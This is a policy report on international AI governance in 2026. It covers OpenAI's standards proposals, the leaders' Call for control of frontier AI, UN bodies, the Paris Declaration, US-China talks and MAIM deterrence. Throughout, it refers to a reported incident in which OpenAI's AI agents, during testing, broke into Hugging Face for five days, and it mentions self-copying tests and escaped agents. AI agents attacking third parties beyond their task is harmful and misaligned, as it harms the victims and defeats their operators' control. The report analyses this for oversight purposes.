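A company that helps to write the rules can shape them to suit itself. Compliance costs can keep competitors out. An audit programme costing $10 million a year would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one earning $50 million. Standards may also copy what the company already does. OpenAI is developing its own framework for reporting incidents in which models misbehave, and Lehane hopes it will inform federal policy. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the company's part in several efforts to write standards.

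The July plan would benefit OpenAI more directly. Countries would join a safety forum partly to obtain American models, which OpenAI sells, and certified customers abroad would be less likely to lose access suddenly. The forum would therefore also be a sales channel, and its staff might hesitate to fail a large customer or a leading supplier.

OpenAI replies that strict rules should apply only to the few laboratories with the most capable models. Altman told his October interviewer that he opposed licences for models a generation or two behind the frontier, even if some bad things happened as a result. Lehane adds that the large laboratories now mostly set their own rules for frontier risks, so public standards would reduce their power. This is a good reply to the charge that OpenAI wants to burden start-ups. It is less convincing against the suspicion that the company wants mild rules for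 itself, because the September standards would bind it only where a government chose to adopt them. In July, Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, sensibly urged the G7 to accept the industry's offer on condition that the result was enforceable.

### Elected governments and the "free world"

Altman wants international rules because he expects systems of extraordinary ability within a year or two, and thinks the world will enjoy their benefits only if it can trust them. He also thinks cooperation would help prevent a few people from holding all the power. Without global standards, he warns, the only option left may be severe restrictions that each country imposes separately. That last reason is commercial as well as political, since a company that sells everywhere would much rather meet one set of rules than dozens.

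He also insists the companies should not make the final decisions. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," he told the G7 leaders, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). He thinks technologists know about AI but have no special wisdom about humanity, so citizens and their elected representatives should make the rules.

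The September proposal respects this principle in one way, because each national government would decide what became law. But he told the G7 that the rules belonged to "the citizens of the free world", and under his July plan an American-led forum would write them for every country that wanted the models. For example, if voters in Kenya, a democracy with its own AI safety institute, elected a government that rejected one of the forum's rules, Kenyan companies might lose access to the models.

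## The national leaders' call of September 2026 and the response at the United Nations

Twenty-two leaders, including Kenya's president, William Ruto, asked on 21 September 2026 for a different kind of body, which United Nations members would create together. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, organised the appeal, partly by text message. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) report in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* that Canada's Mark Carney agreed within ten minutes. Støre thought some leaders had to step forward because he heard President Trump saying that only beating China mattered.

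### What the leaders asked for

The office of the President of the Republic of Finland published the text as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It refers to that summer's break-ins, insists that AI must remain under human control, and makes three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to judge the risks.
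- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

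Mandatory testing before deployment would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. Governments would also need rules on how companies run their tests and use models internally. The leaders address their demand for mandatory testing to companies, but no company can impose testing on its competitors without a law, which the leaders do not promise in the Call.

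The call's wording on the institution is cautious. A body that "enables" verification might only develop methods and train inspectors, leaving states to check one another. Stubb was a little firmer in the launch announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), where he urged UN members to act so that such institutions would exist. The call commits nobody to creating one and sets no deadline.

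The Call's most original idea is that AI reaching a certain level of ability would trigger a meeting of states. Suppose states set the threshold at a model that can do most of the research needed to build its successor, and a company in California built one that it used only internally. The meeting would happen only if the company or its evaluators reported this and the US government let the report leave the country. By the time ministers met, the successor might already be in training. The Call does not propose any power to stop the training, or even to find a state in breach, as the IAEA's Board can. Still, an agreed trigger would be useful because governments would not have to argue first about whether the situation was serious enough for a meeting.

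### Who signed and who did not

The 22 signatories at launch represented 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries were Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, the Netherlands, Ireland, Germany, Spain, Moldova, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Canada and Australia.

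Press counts differ, probably because of Finland's two signatures and the Commission. The Future of Life Institute counted 22 countries, the same as the number of names. In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries plus the Commission, which matches the list if Finland is counted twice. She also listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as important absentees. The Call stayed open to other leaders. Britain, France and Japan have since signed a declaration in Paris that mentions the Call with approval, though this does not amount to signing it.

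None of the 20 countries is home to a leading frontier developer, so the signatories were mostly asking for control over other countries' companies. They have some means of pressure, though the Call does not threaten to use them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Commission enforces the AI Act in a market of about 450 million people.

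The Future of Life Institute thought governments should stop exploring and act. In *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published three days after the Call, it asked every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and shut out companies that failed basic safety requirements. This plan needs no new institution, but it depends on many countries joining. A developer that earned 0.5% of its revenue in Norway could ignore a Norwegian ban, but it would lose much more revenue if all the signatories banned it.

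The institute also wanted a halt to recursive self-improvement, which the Call does not mention. Its policy director, Mark Brakel, repeated the point in a reply to the Call on 28 September. AI Safety Connect, a group that brings diplomats and AI researchers together, also issued a statement that month on limiting recursive self-improvement. A capability threshold could cover recursive self-improvement, but only if states based it on how much AI research AI systems were doing.

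### What the UN already has

The "existing mechanisms" include the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Both cover only non-military AI. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) traces them to *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by a UN advisory body that moved the discussion from principles to designing institutions.

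The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they review existing research and summarise what is relevant to policy, without recommending policies. For example, they can warn that a danger is growing but cannot tell governments which law to pass. The United States still opposed the panel, and in February 2026 it and Paraguay cast the only two votes against the panel's membership, with 117 countries in favour.

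The Dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss AI. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and the panel released its preliminary report there. According to Hickok and colleagues, the report gave evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. At the meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced a pledge on child safety, a global fund for AI, a network to help countries build expertise, and an initiative on AI's environmental effects. These measures matter to the many countries that will never host a frontier laboratory, but they do little to control such laboratories.

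After the Hugging Face attack, the panel also took up that problem, and on 21 September it warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". Neither the panel nor the Dialogue has the right to enter a laboratory or demand documents, and the Dialogue makes no binding rules. The panel's members could read METR's published report on the attack, but OpenAI decided who saw the transcripts behind it.

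A panel without powers can still lead to something stronger. Governments founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, it published its first assessment in 1990, and countries signed a climate treaty in 1992. That was fast for diplomacy, but four years would be slow for AI. Guterres, who called for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address on 22 September, leaves office at the end of the year, so his successor will decide how hard to push.

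### Three requests to the Security Council

Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). NYU CIC's *Aware but Unwired* describes an informal session on 2 September 2026. Three weeks later, France called the first meeting to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). The meeting was a briefing, at which members hear from experts and state their positions.

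Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, made the strongest request, which was for governments to license frontier AI. The panel could not recommend this in its own reports. He also asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He said of the companies, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," and rejected their explanation that competition forces them to hurry.

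OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for the standards and incident reports that his company had proposed two days earlier. He also asked for secure channels through which governments, technical experts and the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure could warn one another about new threats. He said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could monitor it and keep it safe. The *Statement on Superintelligence* sets a similar condition for lifting a ban, but Altman did not suggest who besides the company should judge the evidence.

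Anthropic's Dario Amodei recommended starting with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). States would also need ways to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments. He wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying other countries of incidents that threaten global security.

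Amodei's proposed weapons ban would be easy for states to sign because it would change little by itself. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids biological weapons, whether or not their makers use AI. A new agreement would go further only if it required states to stop companies from supplying models that help people build these weapons. Amodei's second request, for verification, would then become the important one.

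Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents do, so that outsiders could study incidents and improve their defences. He worried more about the gap between those who have powerful AI and those who do not than about powerful AI itself, and he recommended open-source tools to narrow that gap. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with Bengio's licences, because a regulator that withdrew a licence could not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

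The companies' warnings would have been more convincing if their conduct had matched them. Altman and Amodei both told the Council that they would slow down when safety required it. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) points out that both companies had released new models in the week since they began calling for a slower pace. The releases do not prove carelessness, but outsiders had no independent way to tell whether safety required a slowdown at that point.

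### The American refusal

President Trump had already answered on 22 September, when he told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. He said the country was far ahead of China and would stay ahead, and that he would not stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution". In the Council the next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, urged each government to develop its own expertise and institutions. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, he said international cooperation would then mean sharing best practices.

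Part of this is reasonable, because countries need people who understand AI whatever treaty they sign, and they can start training them now. Washington has an obvious interest in the rest, since a strong global regulator would mainly restrain American companies, and the United States would have only one vote among many. But expertise is of limited use without access to the models. Norway's experts can test an unreleased American model only if its developer and the US government allow it, and in June Washington restricted foreign access even to models already on sale.

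China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. But China's leaders did not sign the Call, and being open to oversight in general is a much smaller commitment than admitting inspectors. Russia's deputy ambassador, speaking at the same meeting as Altman, wanted people to keep control of AI but thought each state should decide its own controls.

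A single veto can stop the Security Council from creating an inspectorate, so the American refusal rules this out for now. The General Assembly can set up bodies by majority vote, as it did with the panel, but it cannot require a country to let inspectors in. The remaining possibility is a treaty among willing states.

In 1997 Norway hosted the final negotiations on a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. About 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The treaty made the weapons disreputable and led to the destruction of tens of millions of them. But Finland, Estonia and Latvia, all signatories of the AI Call, have since left it because they fear Russia, which never gave up its own mines. An AI treaty without the leading powers could lose members in the same way, and it would achieve less in the meantime because its members would have few frontier models to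 give up.

### The Paris Declaration

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, brought governments and companies together in Paris on 9 November. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments, ten companies and four members of civil society, including AI Safety Connect and Bengio's organisation LawZero. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies. The Japanese developer Sakana AI no longer appeared.

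Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and France's Mistral signed the Declaration, but Google, Meta and China's developers did not. Only five of the 20 countries that launched the Call signed it. The Declaration therefore lacked much of the Call's geographical breadth, but it had the signatures of companies that could carry out its promises.

| Subject | The Call | The Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before deployment, with independent evaluation | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
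| Standards | Governments coordinate common ones | Signatories build a common framework, and national authorities set or recognise the safety standards |
| Incidents | Governments share reports of serious ones | Governments and companies share information and use rapid alerts |
| Shutting models down | Not covered | Developers keep the means to do so, including during training and internal use |
| Whistleblowers | Not covered | Governments offer confidential channels |
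| Capability thresholds | States meet when AI crosses one | Not covered |
| New institution | UN members explore creating one | Signatories explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |

The Declaration improves on the Call in several respects. It applies to training and internal use, where the summer's break-ins began. It commits signatories to publishing their evaluation results, except for sensitive findings, in a standard format. This would let a country without its own laboratory compare models. It also recognises the need for legal rules on who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage across a border.

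The promise to keep a means of shutting models down covers only operations within the developer's control, not copies that someone has stolen or downloaded. The developer must also know when a shutdown is needed. The agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted five days and involved about 17,600 actions, by Hugging Face's count, and OpenAI was slow to recognise the agents as its own. Faster alerts between companies might have helped more than a better way to shut the agents down.

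All of the commitments are voluntary. Developers promise to comply strictly with standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this requires nothing new where a government has no such standards, and there is no penalty for breaking the promise. The Dutch version adds "verification" to the Canadian version's list of areas that need immediate results, but does not specify who would verify what.

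The proposal for an international institution was weakened the most. In September the leaders wanted UN members to explore creating one, with three stated functions. In November the signatories agreed only to explore whether some mechanism would help and what it might cover, in a passage about sharing information on incidents. The language may have been softened to get OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain to sign. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) thought the text was too weak.

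### The campaign for red lines

CeSIA had wanted something much firmer for over a year. In September 2025 it launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* with The Future Society, a policy non-profit, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The campaign asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it. One of its examples is letting AI control nuclear weapons.

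The organisers left the choice of prohibitions to governments, and Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* mocked this as leaving out the hard part. The organisers were more specific about what an agreement would need: a clear list of prohibitions, verification that auditors could check, and an independent body to oversee it. They asked for the body itself, which was a firmer demand than the 22 leaders made a year later.

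More than 200 people signed at the launch, including Geoffrey Hinton, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Altman and Amodei did not sign. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* links their absence to the demand for binding rules, because both had signed an earlier, vaguer statement on extinction risk. By September 2026, Amodei was asking the Security Council for a ban on AI-made biological weapons, which is effectively a red line.

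Red lines have a political advantage over limits on compute or general ability. Governments that disagree about whether to build superintelligence can still agree that no AI should launch a nuclear missile, and such a rule does not become outdated as algorithms improve. But red lines are harder to apply to what a model might do than to what a state does. A rule that no AI may copy itself without permission, for example, requires a test for that ability, and the Shanghai laboratories that tried such tests got contradictory results. The developer might also not learn that its model had crossed the line until afterwards.

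The campaign's deadline is less than four weeks away. The Paris Declaration, the most recent text that both governments and leading companies have signed, contains no prohibition.

### Britain's G20 year

Britain hopes to make more progress in 2027, when it chairs the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that he wanted a single set of global standards to make AI development safe, Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has spoken of brokering a global agreement, and the government repeated its plan to take standards to the G20 after the Paris meeting, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

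The G20's major advantage over the Call is that all six of the important absentees are members. It also has a useful precedent in the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders created at a London summit in April 2009, during the financial crisis. Carney's proposed "technology stability" body, which would help set norms and limits for AI, echoes the board's name. But the G20 works by consensus, and its statements are not binding. The United States wanted the new board in 2009 but has refused anything similar in 2026. Norway and Finland, which began the Call, do not have their own G20 seats.

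Norway has found a partial way round this. On 12 November its digital minister and Britain's minister for AI signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026). The two countries' AI institutes will share methods for testing models and information about their risks, and the governments will look for ways to support each other's proposals in international forums. The statement creates no legal obligations. It also covers joint work on military AI, which shows that a government can support global limits on AI while still pursuing its military uses.

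Norway will chair digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027 and plans to focus mainly on frontier AI safety, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Those countries could agree on common tests and incident reports without US permission. But whether the tests cover the most capable models will still depend on the US government, which has been more willing to discuss AI incidents with China than to accept a global body.

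## Talks and deterrence between the United States and China

Any binding limit on frontier AI would need the consent of the United States and China, which have nearly all of its developers. In September 2026, within days of rejecting global regulation at the United Nations, the United States agreed with China to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for incidents. According to the American account, the two presidents also agreed in November that people should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. These agreements do not limit what either country may build. Some strategists instead expect each government to restrain the other by threatening to sabotage any project that might give its rival dominance.

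### What each government announced

China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results, the American one in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese one in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is one of the eight points on the Chinese list. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two lists' passages on AI together, and they nearly match. The accounts of the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ much more.

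| Subject | US account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks (September) | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026" | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "in November 2026" |
| Incidents (September) | A two-way communication channel for "SI incidents" | A two-way communication channel for "AI incidents" |
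| Name of the technology (September) | Both sides agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention of such an agreement |
| Military AI (November) | Humans should always be involved in military decisions, according to the Treasury secretary | No mention, though Xi wanted AI to remain under human control |

China does not seem to have adopted the American term "super intelligence". In Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the Shenzhen meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Trump hopes for cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", while Xi speaks of artificial intelligence.

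The September passages contain no limit on training or releasing models, no right of inspection, no penalty and no obligation for either government to use the channel. Wu (2026) of the Associated Press reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts valued the new working groups as a way to stop problems from escalating.

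### What the incident channel could do

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The channel's most obvious use would be to prevent a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. For example, if AI agents under test at a Chinese company broke into an American hospital's network, officials in Washington would have to decide whether China's military was responsible, and a quick message from Beijing could keep them from retaliating.

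But Beijing could send that message only if it knew what had happened. OpenAI took days to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face attack. Each government would therefore need a law requiring companies to report such incidents at once. The recipient would also need a reason to believe the message, because a state that had ordered an attack could call it an accident. Records of the agents' actions would be more convincing than an assurance, but companies and governments may be reluctant to share them.

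The two governments have not published basic details of their AI incident channel. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but the White House's text does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

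The hotline between Washington and Moscow gives some grounds for hope. The two governments agreed to set it up in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. However, they had been negotiating about tests since 1958 and had come close to nuclear war over Cuba the previous autumn. The American experience with China is less encouraging. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two sides had the equipment to talk, which supports the argument in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) that they need "a habit of talking". In September their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

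### Whether the dialogue met in November

China's commerce ministry counts a conversation in September as the first exchange on AI, but American and Chinese officials had already met about AI in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint statement then and held no second round. The September conversation was the first only within the trade talks. It took place during their eighth round, shortly before the summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reports that the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led it.

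On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The round of talks was still due a week later. The presidents touched on AI when they met in Shenzhen, but neither Xinhua nor Bessent described that meeting as a round of the dialogue. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) announced a public discussion of the subject for 23 November.

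As of 5 December, neither government appears to have announced that a November round took place, or any result from one. Officials may have met privately, but the date both governments set has passed without a published definition of an incident, list of contacts or date for the next round.

Placing the dialogue within the trade talks has a clear advantage because Bessent and He meet often and have direct access to their presidents. But it also ties AI safety to tariffs. In September the presidents extended their trade truce by only two months, so a quarrel over trade could easily interrupt the talks on AI. China has used talks as leverage before, suspending arms control discussions with Washington in July 2024 to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan.

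### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

The American account of the November understanding comes from an interview Bessent gave to CNBC on his return. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, he describes the commitment in two ways: humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

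These rules differ if, for example, a general orders an air raid and the drones then choose their own targets. A human launched the operation, so the raid satisfies the second rule, but it breaks the first because the drones make military decisions without human involvement. The first rule also doesn't define involvement, which could mean that an officer studies each target for ten minutes or approves a hundred with one click.

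Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it does not mention military AI. Xi's words might cover weapons, and governments often leave things out of such summaries, so the omission does not prove that he refused. But China can hardly be held to a promise that only an American official has described. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

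Xi and President Biden had affirmed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding would extend that principle to conventional weapons, where both militaries have more to gain from automation. It would also be harder to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that chooses its own target may look exactly like one that waits for permission, and its owner could change the software after an inspection.

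Rules on military use of AI would not cover the systems that most worry supporters of an international body. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, belonged to a private company and had no military purpose.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile been building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, with the city as its likely headquarters. The foreign ministry said the organization is meant to promote cooperation on innovation, help poorer countries share in the benefits of AI, and coordinate national approaches to governance, including technical standards. In July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. They make up about 15% of the UN's membership and do not include the United States. States usually have to ratify an agreement of this kind before it takes effect.

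The organisation's purposes are closer to a development agency's than to the IAEA's. A member might get training for its engineers, help with computing or a model adapted to its language. China's original description stressed respect for differences in national policy and gave the staff no right to enter a laboratory, examine an unreleased model or stop a training run. If a Chinese developer's agents broke into a foreign company, the organisation could host a discussion of the incident, but under that description it could not demand the developer's records.

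China can fairly reply that most governments want access to AI more urgently than they want inspectors, and that the American-led forum proposed by OpenAI also offers access as its main reward. Common technical standards could also help inspectors later. But a body headquartered in China, in which China is by far the strongest AI power, is unlikely to investigate Chinese companies aggressively. The same doubt applies to an American-led forum and American companies. Together, two such bodies could cover most of the world and still leave the leading developers without outside oversight.

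### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who has since joined Meta, argues that the great powers can restrain each other without first agreeing on a treaty. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

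The argument starts with a state whose rival is close to superintelligence. The rival may be able to dominate or disarm everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it loses control. Both outcomes threaten the first state, so it has reason to sabotage the project before its rival finishes. The rival can foresee this, so it has reason not to begin. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this already describes the situation of the leading AI powers, because large AI projects are easier to disrupt than to defend.

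States could still use AI in their economies and armed forces, and only a bid for dominance would lead to sabotage. The paper therefore opposes a secret or government-run race to superintelligence, arguing that it would probably provoke the attacks it was meant to make irrelevant. It also argues against relying on a voluntary moratorium, because states could not tell who was cheating.

A simple calculation shows when the threat is believable. Let *d* be the amount by which sabotage would reduce the probability of the rival's dominance, and *w* the probability that sabotage would start a war. If *D* and *W* are the harm from dominance and from war, a state has reason to act when

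*d* × *D* > *w* × *W*.

Suppose its leaders consider dominance and war equally bad, and put the chance of war at 5%. If they think the rival's project has a 40% chance of success and that sabotage would halve it, *d* is 20 percentage points and the threat is credible. If they put the project's chance at only 4%, *d* is two points, below the 5% chance of war, and carrying out the threat would make no sense. Deterrence therefore depends on what leaders believe about superintelligence. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. A president who regards superintelligence as ordinary progress may not understand why a rival would risk war to stop it.

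### Three conditions and their critics

MAIM depends on rivals being able to see each other's projects, because a state with poor information could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold objects that chips and data centres are poor indicators of progress, that a breakthrough might leave too little time to respond, and that many laboratories are harder to watch than one. Anthropic's disclosure that outsiders had overestimated its training compute gives this objection some support.

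Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They do not think rivals need a perfect view of each other's projects, because a large project employs many people and uses a great deal of compute, and spies can learn about a company without counting its chips. This argument is persuasive for a race that lasts years and involves thousands of staff, but less so for a sudden improvement in algorithms, which a small team could keep secret.

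The states also need to know which projects would provoke a response. Hendrycks and his co-authors emphasise one line, AI research that AI systems carry out without people, which is the fastest form of recursive self-improvement. David Abecassis of MIRI, one of the researchers behind its draft treaty, argues in *Refining MAIM* for an earlier line, because a rival might have little time to act once such research had begun. But an earlier line would forbid a wider range of useful work, and states would be less willing to respect it. Companies are also likely to hand research over to AI gradually, so there may be no single day on which a project crosses the line.

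Defenders of deterrence reply that it has often worked with vague red lines, and that governments can make those lines clearer by talking. NATO never published a complete list of the Soviet actions that would have led to war, but the Soviet Union could recognize what would count as an invasion. Neither the United States nor China has publicly identified a stage of AI development that it would respond to with sabotage, and neither can be deterred by a red line that the other keeps secret.

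The third difficulty is escalation. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation for a nuclear attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to act before anybody has attacked it, a difference that Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the American think tank RAND stress in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. The victim might see an action the attacker considered self-defence as an unprovoked act of war. Hendrycks and his co-authors want the powers to agree in advance on which responses are proportionate, use the least destructive ones first, and keep large data centres away from cities so that an attack would harm fewer people.

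Another problem, raised by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, is that the victim can often recover. A nuclear exchange would destroy a country, while a disrupted AI project might resume within months, better protected and better hidden. Recovery makes *d* smaller in the calculation above. The defenders can answer that a rival could attack again, and that even a short delay gives time to negotiate. But each attack would increase the risk of war and make the victim less willing to negotiate.

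Frightened governments might attempt sabotage even if it worked badly, so the criticisms do not show that it is unlikely. They do show that MAIM is a poor substitute for an agreement, because most of what would make it stable requires one. Rivals would have to discuss red lines, explain accidents and let each other see enough to avoid attacking by mistake. Inspections would help more than the incident channel, but the channel would still be useful, since a government whose data centre had failed might suspect sabotage when the cause was a fault or an escaped AI agent.

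MIRI's draft treaty also relies on the threat of force, but only to enforce limits its members have already accepted. Under MAIM, each state decides for itself when another has gone too far.

### The gap in compute

China has less computing capacity for AI than the United States, which puts the two in unequal positions for both talks and threats. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI compared a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* estimated that the Huawei site had about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

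At 7% of the capacity, the Inner Mongolia site would need about 14 months for a training run that took 30 days in Tennessee, if both sites used their chips equally well. Better algorithms would shorten that time. If they became six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the Chinese site could achieve the same result in 30 days about 18 months after the original run. The national gap is smaller. By the UN panel's figures, the United States has five times China's share of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, equivalent to about 11 months of such progress. These are rough estimates of how far hardware alone might hold China back. Chinese developers could do better by designing more efficient models or renting chips abroad.

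A lead like this gives the United States room to slow down for a few months without being overtaken, but it also makes American leaders reluctant to do so, because they would be giving up an advantage. China could gain from a joint limit that stopped the United States, but it would refuse one that preserved the gap. Under MAIM, the country that is behind has the stronger motive for sabotage, so a growing American lead could increase the danger to American projects.

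Washington has been trying to preserve its lead over China. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres. Bessent told CNBC that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while trying to develop their own. He thought those companies were probably many years behind. The controls may allow more time for safety work, but they also push China to build a supply of chips that foreigners cannot monitor, which would make a compute limit harder to verify.

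### How far cooperation might go

There is some evidence that the two governments can cooperate. They agreed on the dialogue and the channel within a week of discussing them in the trade talks. Both have an interest in preventing accidents, and Xi repeated in Shenzhen that they should coordinate against AI's risks. According to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026), China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to prevent the misuse of AI together, which goes a little further than the September text. Rivals can also make agreements, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited their missiles while each was trying to build better ones.

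But mistrust is deep. In a White House memo written before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Michael Kratsios alleged that Chinese organisations were stealing American companies' most advanced AI on an industrial scale, Axios reported in *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). After the September summit, Kratsios wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The disputes over chips and export controls were still unresolved after Shenzhen, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), and Xi warned that mishandling Taiwan could seriously disrupt relations.

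Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview insisted that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two governments seem able to agree on rules that don't affect their relative positions, such as warning each other of accidents. A limit on training, however, would directly affect the lead that Washington wants to keep and Beijing wants to close.

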